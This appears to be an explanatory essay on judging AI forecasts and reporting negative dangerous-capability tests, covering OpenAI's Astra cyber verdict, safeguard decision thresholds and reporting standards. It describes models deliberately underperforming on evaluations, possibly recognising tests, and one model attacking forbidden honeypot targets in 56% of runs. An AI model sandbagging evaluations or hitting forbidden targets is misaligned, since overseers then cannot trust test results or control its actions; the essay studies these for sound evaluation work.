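METR is now changing the design. Shorter, more intensive and perhaps better-paid experiments might persuade keen AI users to take part. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't choose which ones to submit, but the experiment would be less realistic than the first trial. METR could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would be even less willing to join, and the study would have less statistical power.

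### Five problems out of fifteen

The second failed forecast concerns LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems that is regularly updated with new ones. When it first appeared, no model could solve any of its hard problems without outside tools. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's forecasts, made between 20 November and 20 December 2025, of the best model's score on those hard problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

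After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, so the best result so far had already reached the level that the median expert expected for the end of 2030. According to a reader's comment under the post, this set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 62% for its true success rate. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The result therefore suggests that GPT-5.2's true rate is above 14%, but it doesn't rule out 14%.

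Many models had attempted the benchmark, and the highest of several scores is probably partly luck. The table shows how often a score of at least five would occur. Its last column gives this frequency for the highest of five independent scores, whether they come from five equally good models or from one model on five sets of problems.

| True success rate | One score of at least 5 out of 15 | Highest of five scores at least 5 out of 15 |
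|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 14% | 5% | 22% |
| 20% | 16% | 59% |
| 33.3% | 60% | 99% |

If five models each had a true rate of 14% and their scores were independent, at least one would match GPT-5.2's score more than a fifth of the time. The scores would not be fully independent, because the models attempt the same problems.

The other models' results make luck a less likely explanation. According to the same comment, the best four models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, or about 7%, and the others had solved none. A model with a 7% success rate would almost never solve five. The commenter also argues that GPT-5.2's score exaggerates the progress, because the four models had solved three different problems among them and GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. That caution is fair for such a small set, but the four models together had four chances at each problem,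 so their combined 20% is not comparable with one model's 33%.

The panel had to predict the best score any model would get, so forecasters should have allowed for some luck raising that score. The institute notes that scores on later sets of problems may be lower, but that the question will still settle at 33% or more. The highest score therefore counts even if it comes from an unusually easy set. A forecaster could have judged the models' true success rates correctly and still have predicted too low a number.

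So the median forecast was certainly too low, but GPT-5.2's true success rate is only probably above 14%. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The result supports this, particularly since the survey had only just closed and any better score in 2026 would increase the forecast's error. But the support is weaker than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests, because a few problems make up the whole difference.

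### The forecaster or the model

GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, and that result and its confidence interval would be the same if nobody had made a forecast. The failed forecast therefore adds nothing to the evidence about the model. It shows that the panel misjudged AI progress or misread the question.

The forecast can still affect what we believe about the model's capability by changing our prior. Suppose GPT-5.2's success rate is either 14% or 33%. Five successes in 15 are about six times as probable at the higher rate. Someone who began with even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of 86%. Someone who trusted the panel, and so began by giving the higher rate a probability of 20%, should now give it 60%. If the panel has a record of guessing too low, we have less reason to begin at 20%.

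A single score is also not enough to show how the forecast should be corrected. The median expert expected a rise of 19 percentage points between 2026 and 2030. If only the starting point was too low, the same rise from 33% gives 52% in 2030. If the experts also underestimated the rate of improvement, the figure should be higher. A score on another set of 15 problems could not show which explanation is right, but scores from several successive models might. Some panel members had expected much faster progress, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

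The developer trial calls for a different correction. It compared work with and without AI over a few months, so it provides no evidence about how quickly models were improving. A forecaster who predicted large time savings because benchmark scores were high should mainly revise that inference. She can keep her estimate of how often Claude passes automatic tests, but she should expect a smaller benefit for experts on large projects and trust people's own impressions of how much time they save less than she did.

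GPT-5.2's score leaves that step as doubtful as before. Contest problems are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, much like the exercises on which AI had already saved time. A model that solves more of them may or may not save experienced developers more time.

### One miss and several

An unbiased forecaster's median should fall below the result half the time, so a single result above the median is weak evidence of bias. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. The institute reports that in an earlier study, domain experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). LiveCodeBench Pro brings the total to four underestimates, which unbiased forecasters would produce only one time in 16 if the results were independent.

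Suppose biased forecasters guess too low 90% of the time and unbiased ones 50% of the time. Biased forecasters are then 1.8 times as likely as unbiased ones to guess too low. If we start with even odds that the forecasters are biased, one low guess raises the probability of bias to 64%, and four raise it to 91%.

However, these benchmark results are not fully independent. A single advance in training could raise scores on several benchmarks at once, and every forecaster who had not expected it would be wrong about all of them. If the other assumptions hold, the true probability of bias therefore lies between the two figures. LiveCodeBench Pro adds more evidence than a fourth benchmark from the earlier study would have, because it comes from a later survey, which tests whether forecasters had since corrected their expectations.

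In METR's trial, the developers, the economists and the machine-learning experts were all too optimistic. All three groups were predicting the same result, so their errors shouldn't be counted as three separate misses. If something unusual about those 16 developers caused the slowdown, it made every group wrong at once. The groups' agreement shows that the expectation was widespread, but only another trial could show whether people regularly expect too much.

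Forecasters in the biology trial with 153 novices also expected AI to help more than it did. In these examples, people underestimated AI on benchmarks and overestimated it in practical work. A forecaster who responded to the benchmark misses by expecting more from AI everywhere would have done worse on both trials. Two trials are too few to establish a pattern, and both tested models from the first half or middle of 2025, but they are a reason to track forecasts of test scores and forecasts of practical benefit separately.

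### Scoring a forecast

To judge how surprised a forecaster should be by a miss, we need the probabilities they gave, not just their median and the direction of the miss. Suppose two experts both gave a median of 14%, but one was nearly certain that the result would fall between 10% and 18%, while the other allowed for anything from 2% to 60%. A score of 33% shows that the first expert was badly overconfident, but it is within the range the second expert allowed for.

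The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the event is that some model scores at least 33% in 2026, and it happens, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance gets 0.95², or 0.90, and one who gave it 30% gets 0.49. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger use the Brier score in *How well can large language models predict the future?* to compare AI models with human forecasters. The best model in their sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and superforecasters did somewhat better.

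The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p equals q, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

METR's payments to the experts in the first developer trial did not always reward them for reporting their true average expectation. Most could earn up to $50, and the payment fell with the square of their error, but never below zero. They were guessing the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it, so a guess of 2 meant that AI would make developers twice as fast. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the ratio is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 3, which gives an average of 1.8. Without the floor at zero, reporting 1.8 would maximise her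 expected payment. With the floor, she can expect about $11 for reporting 1.8 and $30 for reporting 1, because a very large error costs her no more than a moderate one. Becker and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and say that they chose the rule for simplicity. It probably did not cause the experts' wrong forecast, since the developers, who were paid by the hour, also expected AI to save them a lot of time.

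Even a proper scoring rule needs many questions before it can identify good forecasters. The institute hopes to find the panel members who were most accurate on questions like the LiveCodeBench Pro one, and to see what they believe about other topics. On that question alone, anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would look skilled. Questions whose answers were lower than most people expected, such as the time saved in METR's first trial, would help separate forecasters who can judge AI progress from those who always guess high.

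## Reporting tests that find no dangerous capability

In early August 2026, OpenAI could not tell whether its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical, and it tightened its security as though the model had. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Anthropic judged that two of its 2026 models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, had not crossed its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A conclusion like Anthropic's is harder to support than OpenAI's because it depends on what the models failed to do. Readers can assess it only if the developer reports how hard it tried to make the models succeed, and developers have often left that out.

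### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a Critical level. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks that exploit them, called zero-day exploits. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

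OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. The night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it had decided it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training.

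A second post, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), gave the evidence for the final verdict. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

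The unreported flaws are the best evidence against memorisation, since Astra could hardly have memorised them. But the published evidence does not quite match the definition, which requires success against "many" systems without human intervention. OpenAI describes only a few targets and does not explain how much the experts contributed. The definition also does not say how many systems count as "many". OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, and being slightly too quick to call a model dangerous does less harm than being too slow.

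OpenAI's post also reports negative results, though they concern Astra's behaviour rather than its ability. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and added "honeypots", forbidden targets that a model might attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI does not say in the text of the post how many tests it ran, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's true rate. Astra may also have recognised the tests, which would make the result less reassuring.

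OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical verdict at Astra's launch on 3 September. OpenAI has since revised the system card, its main safety report on the model. On 22 September it added results from updated alignment tests, and on 29 September an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A new agent product is a new harness, so negative results from before its launch may not apply to it.

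### Acting before the answer is known

In August, OpenAI acted as if Astra had reached the Critical level without claiming to believe it. That can be the right choice, because overestimating a model's capability and underestimating it do very different amounts of harm.

Let p be the probability that the model has the capability. If the developer uses light safeguards and the capability is present, the missed danger costs L. If the developer uses strong safeguards and the capability is absent, the needless safeguards cost C. The expected cost of light safeguards is therefore pL, and that of strong safeguards is (1 − p)C. Strong safeguards are the better choice when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

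p > C / (C + L)

Suppose missing a danger would be 99 times as bad as using needless safeguards. The bar for keeping strong safeguards is then a 1% probability that the model has the capability. If a developer starts at 30% and the model fails a test with a sensitivity of 90%, she should use the formula from the discussion of Uranus and Mercury to lower her probability to about 4%. She should believe that the model probably lacks the capability, but she should keep the strong safeguards because 4% is still above the bar.

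She needs a sensitivity of almost 98% to get below 1% with a single test. The table shows the sensitivity needed for other starting points and costs.

| Probability before the test | L = 19C (bar 5%) | L = 99C (bar 1%) | L = 999C (bar 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 91% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Two imperfect tests can take the place of one nearly perfect test. If the model fails two tests, each with a sensitivity of 90%, and the tests' possible flaws are unrelated, the probability that it has the capability falls from 30% to about 0.4%. But the tests may share a flaw, such as deliberate underperformance by the model. If the chance of such a flaw is above about 2.4%, the probability that the model has the capability stays above 1% however many tests it fails.

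The rule assumes that strong safeguards prevent the whole loss, but they may not. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If safeguards prevented only half of the loss, they would be worth less, so the bar would rise from 1% to about 2%. Limited protection from safeguards is a reason to consider other measures rather than to relax. For example, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and planned to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

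### Whether anyone could prove absence

A developer might object that this rule makes it almost impossible to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If L is large enough, no test is good enough, so the developer would have to treat every model as dangerous whatever the results, and there would be little point in testing.

The objection has some force. To show with 95% confidence that a test has the sensitivity of almost 98% needed in the example, a tester would have to use it on about 126 systems known to have the capability and detect the capability in every one. There may be no such systems for a new and dangerous capability. Needless safeguards also hurt people. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including network defense.

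But the difficulty mainly affects models near the threshold. A much weaker model will fail even easy tests, which can have very high sensitivity. The probability that it has the dangerous capability is also low before testing. If that probability is already below the bar, the developer doesn't need a test to justify light safeguards.

The developer can also choose among more than two sets of safeguards. If the burden of extra monitoring is 1/999 of the loss it would prevent, monitoring is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. If the burden of delaying the release is 1/9 of the loss, delay is worthwhile only above 10%. A developer who estimates the probability at 4% should therefore monitor the model but need not delay it. OpenAI's response in August was partly like this, since it restricted and monitored work on Astra without stopping all of it.

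When a model is close to the threshold and the tests are weak, "we cannot rule it out" may be the correct conclusion. The objection is then a reason for the developer to improve the tests, not to assume the capability is absent.

The harder problem is that nobody knows L. People can name an enormous loss or a small one depending on whether they want to block the release or go ahead. The rule makes that disagreement visible but can't settle it. If the developer publishes the bar before testing, other people can dispute it before anyone knows whether it would allow the release.

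### What readers need to know about a test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. It applies only to benchmarks, although many of the criteria would suit other tests. It rates only the reporting, so a developer could get a perfect score for a full description of a very poor test, but that description would let readers see the test's flaws.

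Several criteria concern the link between the test and the danger. A developer should describe who might misuse the model and how, give a sample question, and state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against the capability. In one of the standard's invented examples, the developer worries that novices with about $15,000 could make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, so it gives the model a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems. A score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, because answering the questions is much easier than helping in a laboratory. Developers should also say whether they chose the cutoff before or after seeing the result.

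McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe elicitation by stating the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the prompts and tools, and the limits on time and tokens. A low score from a model with its safeguards on may show only that the safeguards work. Removing the safeguards may also lower a model's score. OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its performance. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

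The criteria on results require developers to report a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and the scores under any other test conditions they tried. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that scores 47.3% on average with the standard setup, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. With better software around it, higher limits and a choice of the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. They do not apply the 60% cutoff to this example, but if they did, the developer would rule the capability out with the standard setup and not with the better one. She could not learn this from the confidence interval around the first score, however narrow, because it accounts for chance but not for poor elicitation.

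A score also means little without a comparison, usually with human experts. The experts' scores also depend on elicitation. Experts who have too little time or no reason to try will score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The standard therefore requires the developer to report how many experts took part, what their qualifications were, how it recruited them, and how much time and pay they had. In another invented example, 15 experts score 62% on average, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 55% would fall within that interval, so it would not be clearly worse than the experts.

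When no human comparison is possible, a developer can compare the model with other models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the level everyone treats as normal may then keep rising, because each new model looks only a little stronger than the last.

The remaining criteria concern the conclusion. The developer should explain which results led to it, what evidence would have changed it, how much time the safety team had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed. The developer should predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months as users find better ways to use it. If the model will be available for anyone to download, the prediction should cover one to two years.

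McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical rule for changing the conclusion. The developer moves the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, and gives this rule to two government institutes before testing. One condition is that the model raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the group without models succeeded 6.6% of the time, so their success rate would have had to rise more than fivefold to meet that condition. A developer who used it for such a hard task could overlook a worrying amount of help from the model. If the developer published the rule, an outside expert could point out the problem.

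### What three reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports at the time. Of the 23 criteria that applied, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report.

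The reporting on individual tests scored much lower than the combined total. For one of o3's tests, OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 criteria at least in part, and for another it met 8 of 22. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. The developers often left out different things, so each could improve its reports by copying the others. For example, on a test of practical virology knowledge that all three used, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled intervals.

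No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the verdict. The last two omissions matter most for a negative verdict. Readers need the account of elicitation to estimate the test's sensitivity, and they need the statement to tell whether any result would have led the developer to call the model dangerous.

The virology test also shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they have to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The models' scores on the easier version may have been close to the highest it could measure, so it could no longer separate them.

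Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Google DeepMind nevertheless judged that the model lacked dangerous capabilities in this area because it did not consistently or completely help people through the most difficult stages. OpenAI placed o3 below its biology threshold even though o3 matched or beat the experts on three of four tests.

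Those verdicts may have been right, because laboratory work takes more than good written answers. But when a model scores high, the developer can no longer rely on the usual argument that a dangerous model would have scored higher. The developer needs other evidence that the capability is missing, and should describe it in the report.

Elicitation has gone wrong in practice too. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21 with Anthropic's setup but had scored 0.51 with METR's, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first calculated a score of about 0.15 on its own AI research test, then raised it to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, one score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still correct that its model had no dangerous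 cyber capability, but its low scores were not evidence for that conclusion.

Developers have reasons to withhold prompts and test questions, which may help attackers or have commercial value. Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it hard to write an exact rule in advance. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk, which the developer could revise later. OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them.

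Reed and colleagues had all helped to write the standard, and they sent their assessments to the three companies for comment before finishing them. They warn that three reports from a few months of 2025 may not represent later practice, and reports seem to them to have become more detailed over time. Readers can use their counts to decide what to look for in a 2026 system card, but not to infer what any particular card lacks.

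### Stating assumptions and counting attempts

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) goes further than a reporting standard by proposing that regulators require developers to publish every important assumption behind a safety claim and have outside experts review the reasons for each one. Jo and Wilson asked for similar justification of benchmark scores in general, but under this proposal a developer would need the justification before it could continue.

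For an existing model, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions:

- The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause the harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

It is easy to overlook whether an attacker would need the model to have the tested capability. For example, a test may require a model to write a certain kind of attack code when a real attacker could buy that code and use the model for something else. The model may really be unable to write the code, but that would not make the attack much less likely.

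Small doubts about these assumptions add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the three, and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 86%, so the test's sensitivity can't be higher than that. If the model then fails the test, the probability that it has the capability can only fall from 30% to about 6%, however many attempts the developer makes. To get below 1%, the developer would have to be more than 99% sure of each assumption.

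Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify the assumptions for misuse, at least with enough expert help. The testers can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart are much less hopeful about a model that acts on its own, because it might find a route that no human thought of, or fail the tests on purpose.

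Predicting the danger of future models requires further assumptions. Developers look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor appears early enough for a test to catch it before the dangerous ability emerges. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to establish whether there will be a gap between the two, or how large it will be.

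They conclude that a developer should stop development if it cannot justify its assumptions. They also believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule would stop a good deal of work. Whether that is reasonable depends on L and C, and people who think a long halt would have serious downsides will reject it. Their demand that developers publish the assumptions is easier to accept, because even a regulator who disagrees about when to stop development needs to know which assumptions nobody has checked.

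Developers should also report every attempt. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that researchers should do this when they claim a language model has made a scientific discovery. Researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts, so the published successes make the models look more useful than they are. Mossel also wants the full record of prompts and replies, since readers otherwise cannot tell how much the researchers contributed.

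A developer testing for dangerous capabilities may prefer to publish the failures rather than the successes. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time, and the developer tries five equally effective setups, with ten attempts each. There is an 88% chance that at least one setup produces no successes. If the developer publishes only that setup, readers will see ten failures in ten attempts. The chance that all 50 attempts fail is only 0.5%, so the complete record would almost certainly reveal the capability.

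This can happen even if she is honest, because she might regard four of the setups as trial runs and the one with no successes as the real test. If she names the main setup in advance and reports the others as well, readers can check her choice.

### Outside evaluators and sensitive details

An outside evaluator has less to gain from a negative result if the developer does not control its work. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluators. To follow the standard, SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for a version without safety training or filters. It publishes which versions it received and states when its access was too limited to support a judgement. It accepts no funding that depends on the results.

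SecureBio also keeps control of the analysis. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. OpenAI had more power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had the right to review and approve.

SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private even from developers and gives them only overall scores, so that they cannot tell which tasks to train on. Such secrecy usually guards against inflated scores, but it also makes a negative result more reliable. A developer that knew the questions could train the model to fail those questions while leaving most of its dangerous knowledge intact.

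The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. According to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should state which risk a test is about and what kind of user it represents. If a model fails a test that imitates an ordinary user, the failure is little evidence about what a skilled attacker could get the model to do, so it should carry little weight in a judgement about misuse.

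According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold some details, such as chemical, biological and cyber datasets and methods for jailbreaking models. A reader might learn something from a detailed question about making a pathogen more dangerous, or from a good answer to it. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models.

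When a test is kept secret, readers can't tell how hard or how relevant it is. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing at least one question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Their invented example hides the pathogen and the method but shows the question's structure and how difficult it is compared with the rest of the test. A developer that has to withhold more can show the material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Together with SecureBio's practice, these two options give three levels of access.

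| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The claim, the cutoffs, the number of tasks and attempts, scores with their uncertainty, the versions and safeguards tested, a redacted question, and what would change the verdict |
| The developer and an independent body | Details of elicitation that could help attackers, including jailbreaks, and confidential business information |
| Only the evaluator | Private tasks, their answers and the scoring details |

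Very little in the first row would help anyone build a weapon. Biological risk is a good reason to withhold a laboratory protocol, but not to withhold the number of attempts or the result that would have changed the developer's mind.

The independent body should state whether the testers tried methods that a capable attacker would use, and whether anything in the withheld material weakens the conclusion. If it confirms only that it saw the prompts, readers still do not know whether the prompts were any good.

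### A model entry for a failed test

The invented entry below reports a negative result on a simulated company network. It uses the 30% starting probability and the 1% bar from the earlier example.

| Part of the entry | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M can take over a company network of this kind in at least 5% of attempts, given a written goal and standard hacking tools. |
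| Threshold | Strong safeguards stay on unless the probability of the claim is below 1%. The developer gave this figure to an outside institute before testing. |
| Attempts | 60 attempts with the main setup and 40 with four trial setups, all without success. The best attempt completed 14 of 20 steps. |
| Elicitation | The model had extra training to stop it refusing. Two teams wrote prompts separately, and raised the token limit until the model stopped improving. A human expert completed the network through the same harness. |
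| Upper bound | A success rate of 4.9%, with 95% confidence, for this network and the main setup only. |
| Sensitivity | About 90%. A model with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once in 60 attempts 95% of the time. The developer gives a 94% chance that the network is typical and that the setup brings out what the model can do. |
| Untested assumptions | The model did not fail on purpose. Attackers do not have a much better harness. Other networks of this kind are not much easier. |
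| Verdict | The probability of the claim falls from 30% to about 4%. The model probably lacks the capability, but the developer has not ruled it out, so the strong safeguards stay on. |
| What would change it | The safeguards can be relaxed if the model also fails a second test with a sensitivity of at least 80% and unrelated weaknesses. A single success, or a new harness that gets past step 14, reopens the question. |

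The upper bound of 4.9% and the probability of 4% are easy to confuse. The bound limits how often the model succeeds in this setup, assuming the setup is sound. The 4% is the probability that the model can do the task at the stated rate, after allowing for the chance that the setup was at fault. A report that gave only the bound would make it look as if the developer had met her target, since 4.9% is below the 5% in the claim.

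The entry also shows where further work would help. Thousands more failed attempts with the same setup could not bring the probability of the claim below about 2.5%, because there would still be a 6% chance that the setup was at fault. If the developer instead had another team build its own harness and try a second network, and so became 99% sure of the setup, 60 failed attempts would leave the probability at about 2.3%. With that assurance and 100 failed attempts, it would fall to 0.7%, and she could relax the safeguards.
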